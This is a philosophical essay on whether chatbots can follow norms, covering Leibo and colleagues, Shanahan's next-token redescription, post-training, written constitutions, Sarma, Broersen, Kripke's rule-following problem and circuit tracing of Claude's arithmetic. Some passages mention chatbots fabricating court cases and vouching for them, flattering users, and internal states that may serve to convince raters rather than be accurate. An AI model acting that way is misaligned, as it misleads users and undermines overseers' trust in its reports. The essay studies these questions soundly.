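In the 2026 paper's example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely completion to "What does Alice do next?" is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would deter her more strongly than Bob's request, and she would recall it whenever apples were present. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she needs no memory to know not to eat the plate, because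 that knowledge is already in the network's weights.

Leibo and colleagues think that people in social situations typically work through three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" These questions describe how the information is organised, and people don't have to ask them in words.

A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and it becomes a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctioning backs it. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to a convention by imagining a change to someone's memories. Suppose a fraction f of a person's memories of people shaking hands in some setting were replaced with memories of people bowing. If the person is sensitive to the convention in that setting, they become steadily more likely to bow as f rises from 0 to 1.

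On this theory, a sanction works mainly as information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newcomer to a library has a 60% chance of chatting and a 40% chance of whispering. After she hears someone hush another reader, the chances become 10% and 90%, although nobody has punished her. Similarly, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately affects what the friend will expect of future prime ministers, even though it does nothing to the current one.

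The theory also explains why norms depend on context. The situation and the person's role are both in the workspace when the network completes the pattern, so shouting is a likely completion in a park but not in a cinema, and what suits a judge doesn't suit a litigant. The theory also explains why norms are often arbitrary, since copying precedent puts little constraint on what people copy. If enough people have frowned on bright clothes at funerals, the frowning becomes a precedent, whether or not wearing black does anyone any good.

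Most appropriate behaviour is automatic because it needs only a short, highly probable completion. Someone who has just learned a rule must retrieve it from memory and reason from it step by step. With repetition the rule passes into the weights, and she lowers her voice indoors without thinking. A competing task, such as remembering a list of digits, should therefore disrupt long chains of reasoning but not short completions. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which mental load removed people's rationalisations of their moral judgements but not the judgements themselves. They also describe expert Hadza bow makers, most of whom justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way" and who did not know about some of the trade-offs. Yet the Hadza get most of their meat with these bows. If a human expert can follow the norms of a craft while giving only precedent as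 a reason, a chatbot's dependence on precedent can't by itself show that it follows no norms.

Leibo and colleagues start with adults who already have a culture, setting aside where that culture came from and how children acquire it. Their theory can therefore explain how norms spread and persist, but not how they first arose. The comparison with language models has the same gap, since those models learned from the writing of people who already had norms. The 2026 paper is also mainly about strangers, with less about friends and families, whose standards depend on their own history.

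The formal definition of a sanction covers any socially caused information that makes the likelier of two actions the less likely one. A stranger's remark that the library café has closed could therefore count as a sanction if it stops someone from going there for coffee, even though it expresses no disapproval. To exclude such cases, the definition would have to mention approval and disapproval, as the informal one does. Leibo and colleagues say that people learn by convention what counts as disapproval. That may be true, but it only explains how people recognise disapproval, not what disapproving of something involves beyond making it less likely.

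### From answers to minds

Another defence of the view is that chatbots have the mental states we normally expect behind norm-governed speech. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, has beliefs and desires, and acts on plans. They first address the objection that language models are "just autocomplete". They see a reason to call chatbots autocomplete, but none to add "just". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A sceptic could reply that text prediction fully explains everything a chatbot does. But if "everything" includes understanding a question, the sceptic has conceded that chatbots understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't.

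Their positive argument has two premises. The first is the observation that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. The second is that mental features come in a network. Whatever understands English questions knows what the words mean. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is a speech act and so an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anyone who accepts the modest first observation is therefore under pressure to accept that ChatGPT also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

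Cappelen and Dever take such behaviour to be strong evidence of a mind, not what a mind consists in. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife reasonably concludes that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Similarly, they argue, stories like the one about the octopus show that fluent talk without understanding is possible, but not how likely it is in ChatGPT's case. They add that people are superb at telling things with minds from things without, with a success rate they would put well above 99%.

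But the strength of evidence depends on the circumstances. A man with a knife beside a body is poor evidence of murder on a film set, where people stage such scenes. People's good record at detecting minds comes from a time when almost nothing except other people could hold a conversation. Developers have since trained machines to produce human-like text, so a machine's fluency is weaker evidence of a mind than a stranger's. This doesn't make the evidence worthless or show that the machine has no mind. One has to look for evidence that the training would have been less likely to produce in a system without a mind.

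In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models meet the conditions that existing philosophical theories set for belief and desire. They consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately, and find a strong case that the models have internal representations. Different theories of representation require that an internal state carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, or result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five conditions.

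Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it mostly produced legal moves. Researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played equally well when the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training and tested it on those, which memorisation could not explain. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model keeps track of the board to predict the next move. The "stochastic parrots" argument holds that language models merely recombine words by statistics. They reply that people also learn by picking up statistical patterns, and that what matters is which abilities the learning produces.

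They also report evidence against their view. Other researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Models about as capable as GPT-4o failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what different people know.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about language models' dispositions to act inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, now break large jobs into parts, test their work and try again when something fails, and it is natural to explain this behavior by what they believe and want. However, users set their goals, and each session starts afresh unless someone adds a memory. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. One possible answer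 is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and aims. Another is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation.

These two answers have different consequences for norms. If each conversation has its own agent, that agent might be responsive to norms for as long as the conversation lasts. If the chatbot's constant aim is to please, it may keep a secret only because the current user would like it to, and it will reveal the secret to the next user who would like to hear it. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about representation is compatible with both answers, because a model may represent a promise as accurately as the Othello model represents the board, yet the promise may have little effect on what the model says.

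### Why a breach is wrong

An account of why people conform to a norm may fail to explain why it is wrong to break it. If a village shuns one family and scolds anyone who helps them, then shunning the family is the norm there on Leibo and colleagues' definition. They accept such results, and note in the 2024 paper that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. A villager who helps the family may say that the scolding is unjustified. The theory might predict her objection and whether her neighbours will come to agree, but it cannot establish that she is right.

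The difficulty also arises outside morality. Suppose every umpire in a baseball league miscounts strikes in the same way, and the players and fans make the same mistake and applaud the decisions, so that the sanctions favour the wrong count. Most of us would say the whole league is misapplying the three-strike rule, but if patterns of sanctioning determine the norm, the league simply has a different rule. A defender can answer that people also sanction bad sanctioning, as when officials review an umpire's decision. Review can correct isolated mistakes, but not a mistake the reviewers share, and any further layer of review could share it too.

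The best reply is that human norms raise the same problem, since a description of a person's brain and upbringing wouldn't explain why she ought to keep a promise. If that gap showed that a system cannot follow norms, then people couldn't follow them either. Similarly, a psychologist who explains how children learn to add doesn't explain why 7 + 5 is 12, but nobody infers that children can't add. What makes an answer correct is a separate question from what it takes to be guided by correctness.

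I think this reply succeeds against anyone who rejects chatbots because their mechanism contains no "ought".

This argument does not resolve the problems with Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm, but the view that learned patterns can amount to following norms doesn't depend on that definition. The argument also doesn't answer Fenoglio's objection, which attributes what chatbots lack to their social position rather than their mechanism.

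The reply also leaves open what a learned pattern is a response to. Someone who learned to keep secrets through praise and blame may have come to respect confidences or only to avoid blame, and the difference shows when she could break a confidence unnoticed. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms change through repetition rather than reflection, so sound arguments are no more likely to shift them than unsound ones. If so, much human conduct conforms to norms without being fully responsive to them. People could still be responsive when they stop to consider a reason, and a chatbot would have to be responsive in such cases too.

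Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, takes a position between the two camps. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale agrees that current language models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but denies that their output is meaningless. People talk meaningfully about black holes and bowel cancer without first-hand knowledge because they rely on communities of experts, and a model trained on what people say may pick up some of the same content. He compares the output to rumours, which emerge from a diffuse social process but which listeners can still interpret, question and trace back. Wolfendale thinks people are different because others can ask them for their reasons and reshape their views.

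The comparison with a rumour suits a chatbot that repeats what many people have written. It works less well when a user objects to the chatbot's reading of her lease and the chatbot defends or changes that reading, since a rumour can't answer an objection. The child in Sellars's account may be a closer parallel, since she too takes part in the practice before she can do so properly. But unlike a chatbot without a memory, she remembers the corrections she receives.

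## Whether training to predict text rules out responding to norms

Schlangen and Fenoglio base their doubt that chatbots take part in norms on what happens or fails to happen between speakers. The simpler argument from prediction starts from the undisputed fact that developers first train language models to predict text. But it also depends on a stronger premise, that predicting text is all the finished system does.

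### What a question to a language model asks

The best-known statement of that premise is *Talking About Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022). Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the user has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast public body of human writing. The same goes for "Twinkle twinkle", which the model continues with "little star", and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. To a reader, these concern a real event, a nursery rhyme and a novel, but in each case the model is predicting which words are likely to come next.

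Shanahan uses this redescription to separate two kinds of knowledge. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The nursery rhyme shows the difference, since one can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that* twinkle twinkle little. The same argument applies to norms. If a manager asks a chatbot whether a user has mentioned a job interview, the redescribed question is which words usually follow such a question. A model could answer properly every time by knowing only how words are used.

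Shanahan wrote the paper in December 2022 and revised it in February 2023, and later authors cite a 2024 version. It discusses models such as GPT-3, which developers often turned into chatbots by adding a hidden script of sample questions and answers. Even then, he limited his claim to the bare language model, and he says he is not arguing that a system built on one could never deserve to be described in terms of beliefs or reasons. He also allows that people could fully trust a model's arguments if somebody reverse-engineered the model and found a mechanism faithful to logic. But then the mechanism inside the trained network matters, and the redescription leaves it out.

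### The objective and the trained system

Suppose a training text contains only correct sums of two three-digit numbers, such as "347 + 586 = 933", and includes 8,100 of the 810,000 possible sums. One network could lower its prediction loss by storing the 8,100 answers, and another could lower it just as far by learning to add columns and carry. Given a sum that the text left out, the first can only guess, while the second gives the right answer. Both networks predict the next token, so describing them that way doesn't show which one learned to add.

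Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, explains the difficulty using a scheme from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr held that any system that processes information needs three separate descriptions, covering the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and how its physical parts carry them out. "It predicts the next token" describes the problem, and an account of chips and matrix multiplication describes the physical parts. Neither describes the representations and procedures, which is where the two adding networks differ. Kelly compares the usual description of language models to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved the valley it did. The training objective is a constraint that many different systems could satisfy.

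Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore can't reason, because pretraining minimises prediction error. They cite work that draws a parallel with natural selection. Selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but describing an eye only as an aid to leaving descendants omits the fact that it sees. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, gives Shanahan a similar answer. Models that learn to complete sentences such as "The capital city of the Netherlands is" also learn to group words into phrases and to represent relations of meaning, although nobody trained them to do either.

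This reply defeats the inference from the training objective, but it doesn't show that any model responds to norms. Van Dijk says explicitly that the reply doesn't require models to "really" understand anything. Millière and Buckner add that a model can do well on a test by exploiting a superficial regularity, and then fail when the wording changes. Kelly raises a separate doubt about assertion. He thinks training preserves forms that recur across many texts but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A model learns what a citation looks like and where one belongs, whereas a careful author includes one because she has read the work. In his view, better prediction can't restore that link by itself, even if the model's internal procedures turn out to be very sophisticated.

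### What post-training changes

The redescription also leaves out the later stages of training. After pretraining alone, the probability of a token is an estimate of how a text by a human author would continue. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable, changes what the number means. In a common version, the training program seeks the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The ideal result has a simple form:

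π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability the earlier model gave to a reply y, r(y) is the reply's score, π(y) is its new probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In the invented example where a user asks for secrecy, the chatbot began its answer with "I promise", "I will" or "I cannot". We can treat each of these as a complete reply and assume that raters like chatbots to be honest about what they can keep private, so they give "I cannot" a score of 2 and the others 0.

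| Reply | Before | After, β = 10 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I promise | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.245 |
| I will | 0.259 | 0.257 | 0.090 |
| I cannot | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.665 |

With the weak penalty, the chatbot refuses with probability 0.665, far more often than the earlier model estimates human authors would. This probability combines the earlier model's forecast with the raters' preferences, so it is no longer a forecast of what anyone would write.

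Shanahan thinks this kind of training makes little difference. In his example, a raw model may be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a", about a controversial politician, with a compliment or a crude insult, while a model whose raters favoured neutrality will continue it with "a well-known politician". For Shanahan, the second model still represents the distribution of human language, only "slightly skewed". That description fits the column for β = 10 but not the one for β = 0.5, so its accuracy depends on how hard developers train. It also fits training with automatic checks poorly, since a program that passes its tests gets the same score whether or not a human author would have been likely to write it.

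Shanahan suggests that we can still describe a tuned model as a text predictor if we think of it as a raw model trained on a larger text that includes the raters' own writing. We can always imagine a text with the right proportions, just as we can imagine a library containing everything Ana might say, in the proportions in which she would say it. That doesn't make Ana a predictor of the library. Shanahan also offers a thought experiment in which, given an astronomical number of raters and endless time, approval alone could turn a generator of random tokens into something about as capable as a conventionally trained model. He concludes that the nature of the final product matters more than the process that produced it. If so, the name of a chatbot's training objective isn't enough to tell us whether it responds to norms.

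Post-training may even make some of a chatbot's internal states subject to norms. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that compares these states to biological organs. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping caused them to be retained, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Fine-tuning on human preferences similarly retains internal states that help to produce factually accurate replies, so these states acquire the function of representing the world and can fail at it. But raters can only reward what looks accurate to them. A false reply that convinces them gets the same score as a true one, so the states might instead have the function of convincing raters, which they can perform perfectly while the chatbot says something false.

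### Training towards a written standard

Developers now write long documents about how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources including the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new version also gives reasons. Anthropic says that models need to apply broad principles to use good judgement in unforeseen situations, The Decoder reports. A few absolute prohibitions remain, such as one on helping with a bioweapons attack.

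According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself writes much of the material used to train it on the constitution, including texts that teach it, conversations in which it might matter, replies that fit its values and rankings of alternative replies. Fortune adds that during training the model criticises its own answers against the principles and revises them. Further training can make the revised answer more probable than the original. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution contains little detail on how Anthropic uses it in training, which makes its influence hard for outsiders to judge.

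OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would dislike the result. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Either aim could involve responding to norms. An official who carries out a policy she would have voted against is following a norm about authority, and she has to know whose instructions count. In the simulated workplace chat, the models that let any colleague cancel a promise failed to identify whose instructions counted.

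Training a model on a standard doesn't guarantee that it will conform to it. On a test it designed, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Even a higher rate wouldn't show that the standard guides the model. A guide dog may behave as a manual requires because its trainer followed the manual exactly. The manual then helps to explain the dog's behavior, just as the parents in Sellars's example help to explain why their child says "red", but it doesn't guide the dog.

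Unlike the dog, Claude was trained on the text of its constitution, and it can quote the document and argue from it. But it learned to write those quotations and arguments in training too, and they may have no influence on what it does elsewhere. Suppose the user writes "keep this secret" in every training conversation about secrets. One model might learn to stay silent whenever those words appear, while another might learn to respect confidences. Both would respond correctly in similar conversations, and they would behave differently only when somebody confided in them without using the phrase. Imperfect compliance is just as hard to interpret, because doctors sometimes breach a professional code that does guide them.

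### Sarma's impossibility argument

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of better training could make a standard guide such a system. The argument has five steps:

1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some limits as impossible to trade away, whatever it could gain in return.
2. It must also be able to halt when one of these limits is threatened, even if continuing has the highest expected value.
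3. Reward training compresses all values into one number, because the method needs a single quantity to improve. This turns limits into weights in a sum.
4. A system trained in this way always goes on to the highest-scoring output and has no means of halting.
5. It therefore fails both requirements and can only mimic a system that responds to norms.

Sarma illustrates the compression with a system in which accuracy adds 100 units to the reward. The system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 units of user satisfaction. Sarma illustrates halting with a pilot whose instruments contradict each other. An autopilot keeps calculating the best course from readings that no longer make sense, but the pilot stops relying on them because continuing would be impermissible.

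On this account, chatbots will always flatter, invent facts and give reasoning that played no part in reaching their conclusions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether court decisions it had invented were real, and it assured them that the decisions were. Sarma also rejects the usual remedies. Sarma argues that training a model to refuse only adds a heavy weight against certain outputs, which a clever prompt can outweigh. A filter that blocks forbidden outputs controls the system from outside, and the principles of a constitution become part of the same reward as everything else.

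The weakest step in Sarma's argument is the inference from how developers trained a chatbot to how it runs. The argument covers systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state. But a reward model normally scores replies only during training. When a user later asks a question, the weights stay fixed and the software doesn't calculate how much reward a reply would earn, so there is no total in which satisfaction could outweigh accuracy. Some systems do generate several replies and let a reward model choose among them, and Sarma's description fits these better. For other chatbots, Sarma's statement that outputs derive from reward maximisation is true only of how they were trained, and the argument requires the maximising to happen while they run.

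Sarma comes close to this objection in the appendices, asking whether the argument would also exclude people, whom evolution "optimised" for reproduction. Sarma answers that evolution produced mechanisms which run by their own logic and don't track reproductive success from moment to moment, and that some of them let people override an impulse. A defender of chatbots can say much the same of a trained network, which doesn't track its reward from moment to moment either. Whether it contains anything that works as an override then depends on the particular network. In another appendix, Sarma denies that such a mechanism could emerge with scale, arguing that a system can't both keep absolute limits and optimise a single measure. These conflict only if the running network is optimising that measure.

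Sarma could reply that a running model still gives every token a single score, and that the standard formula turns these scores into probabilities above zero. Training alone therefore can't make a refusal absolutely certain. But the probability of breaking it can be so small that few people's resolutions are more reliable. If one token scores 30 points below another, then at a temperature of 1 the model draws it about once for every ten trillion draws of the other.

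Scoring replies with a single number does not always let a system trade one goal for another. Suppose that breaking a confidence loses 100 points and that pleasing the user can never earn more than 10. Every reply that keeps the secret then scores higher than every reply that reveals it. Sarma would call this a strong preference and not a real limit, but the paper defines the required mechanism by what it does, and here pleasing the user could never outweigh the penalty. A better objection on Sarma's side is that a system that maximises its average score will accept a 5% chance of giving the secret away to earn 10 points, because that risk loses only 5 points on average. But people who respect a confidence run small risks too, or they could never talk to anybody who knows the person concerned.

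Responding to most norms also doesn't require limits that nobody can trade away. A doctor who misses an appointment to treat an emergency is still responding to the norm of keeping appointments. She has put a weightier norm first, and she will probably apologise. Ordinary promises and rules of politeness can be outweighed in the same way. If Sarma means only that an agent must have a few absolute limits somewhere, then a chatbot without them could still respond to all the norms that can be outweighed.

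Sarma adds that whatever triggers a halt must work without inference, as pain makes a hand pull back from a hot stove. A monitor that reasoned would depend on the faculty it was checking, so it would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. But people often stop because they have worked something out. Someone drafting a reference may realise, after some thought, that one phrase would reveal what a colleague told her in confidence, and delete it. Her reasoning was a check even though it could have gone wrong, and the regress begins only if a check has to be infallible.

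In another appendix, Sarma answers the objection that there is no evidence for this alarm mechanism. Sarma replies that the argument is about what being governed by norms must involve, and that demanding evidence first gives up the distinction between norms and rules. However, one can accept that distinction and still doubt this account of what following a norm requires. The account is also hard to test. Sarma holds that observation can show that the mechanism is absent but never that it is present, and counts flattery and fabrication as signs that chatbots lack it. When people flatter and fabricate, however, Sarma says they have failed to exercise a capacity they have.

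The argument about reward is still a good reason to expect trouble wherever raters favoured two qualities that can conflict, such as accuracy and agreeableness. A developer who wants a limit to hold can't assume training made it absolute.

### Broersen's disconnect

A system may represent a norm accurately and make no use of it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that this is normal for chatbots. He accepts that they have knowledge in the loose sense that a book does, because their answers are often right, but he denies that this knowledge governs their behaviour. His example of a proper connection between knowledge and behaviour is the knowledge-based system of older AI research, which would most likely have behaved differently if its knowledge had been different.

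Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot asked for the rules gives them correctly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know. It then plays quite well until it suddenly makes an illegal move. He argues that the rules it recites come from texts about the rules, its moves come from records of games, and no mechanism connects the two. He once got a chatbot to agree that chatbots should comply with special requests from users, then asked it to stop replying, which it couldn't do. He also observes that chatbots apologise for a mistake and then make the same kind again.

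Broersen uses a thought experiment to argue that nothing connects what a chatbot knows about norms with what it does. If a model were trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but print only legal games, it would learn both patterns. It would recite false rules while playing correctly, with no sign of conflict. The same could be done with texts that teach false grammar in correct English, or with offensive texts that advocate courtesy. Broersen concludes that in ordinary chatbots, too, knowledge and conduct match only because both come from human authors, whose knowledge and conduct were connected. In his view, more training improves the match but only hides the lack of connection.

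He expects the disconnect to be most visible in ethics, where the patterns of good conduct are hardest to learn. He argues that reinforcement learning makes it worse because the raters' moral reasons never reach the model. The model gets its ethical conduct from the raters' verdicts and its ethical knowledge from the books in its training text. This was a fair description of training in which people only picked the better of two replies. It fits less well where, as Anthropic reports, the training material includes the reasons, although training a model on both reasons and verdicts doesn't guarantee that it will connect them.

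The thought experiment shows that a disconnected system is possible, but it can't show that ordinary chatbots are disconnected. A mechanic could build a car whose speedometer isn't connected to the wheels, and the speedometers in other cars would still work. People can also be in the condition Broersen describes. For generations, teachers taught schoolchildren never to end a sentence with a preposition but often did so themselves, and their knowledge of other rules still guided what they wrote.

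The chatbot may instead make illegal moves because it has lost track of the position. When it plays by exchanging lines of text, it has to work out where the pieces are from the list of moves. People playing blindfold have to do the same, and they sometimes make illegal moves even though they know the rules. Giving the chatbot the full position before each move would test this explanation. If the illegal moves largely disappeared, they would be poor evidence that it ignores the rules.

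Broersen's definition also suggests what evidence would count against his view. If behaviour depends on knowledge, changing the knowledge should change the behaviour. An experimenter could tell a chatbot about an invented version of chess in which bishops move at most two squares, and see whether it stays within that limit. A harder test would add the new rule to the training texts, but no games played under it, and see whether the model follows the rule. If it did, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's behaviour comes only from examples of behaviour.

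Broersen partly concedes the point about instructions in a footnote, where he admits that when developers tell a chatbot in a hidden prompt how to behave, its behaviour does rest on stated knowledge. He objects that this works only because training has made the model obedient, and that ethical conduct shouldn't depend on slavish obedience. That is a reasonable worry about ethics, but he has still given up the claim that what a chatbot has been told never affects what it does. A chatbot's own statements can affect what it does too, because it generates each word from the text so far. If it writes "bishops move diagonally" before choosing a move, the sentence may well influence the choice. It need not, however, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct.

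Broersen also answers the objection that people fail to act on what they know. He says that a person who is shown the contradiction gives reasons or excuses, thinks about it and then changes either her conduct or her opinion, whereas a chatbot apologises because it was trained to apologise after complaints. This difference can be tested too. If a chatbot apologises for an illegal bishop move and soon makes another, it has learned only to apologise. If it moves its bishops correctly from then on, and notices the same mistake in a game between two other players, it has done what Broersen expects of a person, at least until the conversation ends.

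## How to tell which rule a system follows

A chatbot that moves its bishops correctly for the rest of a conversation has made only a limited number of moves, and more than one rule fits them. It might be following the ordinary rule for bishops, or a rule that is the same until move 200 and different afterwards. It is hard to say what makes the second possibility false, even when the player is human. Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, using an example from arithmetic. Researchers have since traced part of what happens inside a language model when it adds, so we can now ask Kripke's question about a system whose workings are partly visible.

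### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because until now she has used "+" for a function that Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the sums she has ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, he also grants that her memory is perfect and that she calculates without slips. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. If no fact does, 125 fits what she meant by the sign no better than 5 does. Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus wild and no doubt false, but thinks that if it is false, some fact about her must make it so. That fact must also show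 what she ought to answer, not merely what she will answer.

She might reply that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has only ever counted a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same results for every heap so far and different ones later. He can reinterpret any further instruction in the same way. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. If no director has ever asked, a record of kept secrets fits both "tell nobody" and "tell nobody until a director asks".

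Kripke thought the difficulty came from expecting a finite mind to contain a rule with infinitely many applications. Lawson (2025) disagrees in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, arguing that a person doesn't need to store every answer if she can carry out a process that handles each new case. This seems right, but the sceptic can still ask which process she is carrying out.

### Dispositions and errors

An obvious answer is to consider the sums she would do as well as the ones she has done. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and she was likewise disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked. On the dispositional view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum, whereas someone who meant quus would be disposed to say 5.

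This excludes quus, but Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that matches addition for all the numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest.

Errors cause more trouble for the view that a person means whatever function his answers trace. Suppose a man reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would say that he is adding and getting it wrong, but on this view he is correctly computing a function other than addition. Kripke's more familiar example, which Lawson quotes, is of people who forget to carry. They too mean addition by "+", but for some numbers they aren't disposed to give the correct answer. A person's dispositions include her mistakes, while a rule determines which of her answers are mistakes.

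Defenders of the dispositional view therefore often count only what someone would say under ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and attention. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person would do if her brain were enlarged until it could add numbers of any length, and that she might go mad. And if the ideal conditions include her carrying out her intention to add, defenders are assuming what they were supposed to explain. Ideal conditions do remove some errors in ordinary sums, because a rested person makes fewer slips than a tired one. But a man who has misunderstood carrying will misapply it even when rested, and one can count his misunderstanding as a defect only if one already knows that he was supposed to be adding.

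### Agreement and correction

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for such a fact. He argues instead that people are entitled to say someone means plus when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This practice is useful to, for example, a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" and relies on the grocer to count the way he does. A man who had lived alone on an island since birth could never be mistaken, because nobody would be there to disagree with him and whatever seemed right to him would be right.

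Simon Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than the islander, because its dispositions are also finite and so also fit functions that differ from addition only for numbers larger than anyone will ever use. Whatever seems right to everyone is then right, as in the baseball league where all the umpires miscount strikes. Blackburn also thinks the islander could check his present use of a sign against marks he made earlier. Paul Horwich, who defends a community-based dispositional view, tries to derive the missing "ought" from general principles, such as that one should believe what is true. That explains why one ought to believe that 68 + 57 is 125, given what the words mean, but it doesn't answer Blackburn's point about finite dispositions.

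In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks how they could come to do so. For him, following a rule means consciously and intentionally trying to conform to it while knowing that one may fail.

The creatures begin with an ability that many animals have, which is to respond to a pattern. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food will also peck at triangular doors of new colours, but it can't think about triangularity apart from particular doors. Pettit says that a simple robot could do the same, and he is willing to credit both with beliefs, though not with following a rule. Hunting together requires more, because creatures who set out to catch a certain kind of animal must have the kind itself in mind. They will probably want a word for it, such as "tigroo". Even then, if two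 of them disagree about whether something is a tigroo, they may just part without settling it.

Teaching changes this because a teacher and a pupil both assume there is one pattern to learn. When they disagree, they conclude that one of them has gone wrong and look for a cause, such as bad light or poor eyesight. They may consult other people, but to find out whether the animal is a tigroo, not just to reach agreement, so a majority can be mistaken. Pettit cites a recent suggestion that earlier generations missed the colour violet.

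People can follow a rule in this way without thinking about it every time. Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle that a cowboy leaves alone until an animal strays. For example, someone who bites into a tomato and tastes pepper will look more carefully at what he is eating.

The teacher and pupil had only a finite number of lessons, so a sceptic could still ask which pattern they share. Pettit does better at explaining how creatures could come to distinguish what seems right from what is right. On his account, we should look at whether a machine treats disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

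### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can't tell from the training objective which procedure a network has learned, so they have to look inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They found that it neither looks up the answer in an enormous memorised table of sums nor uses the method taught in school.

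Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. A single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model's computation. Instead of neurons, this network has "features", 30 million of them in this study, and only a few are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activate which others on the way to the answer. They remove the minor connections and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the second network, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace features in Claude itself and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

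To learn what the arithmetic features do, Lindsey and colleagues recorded their activity on 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths that run in parallel:

- Rough size. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

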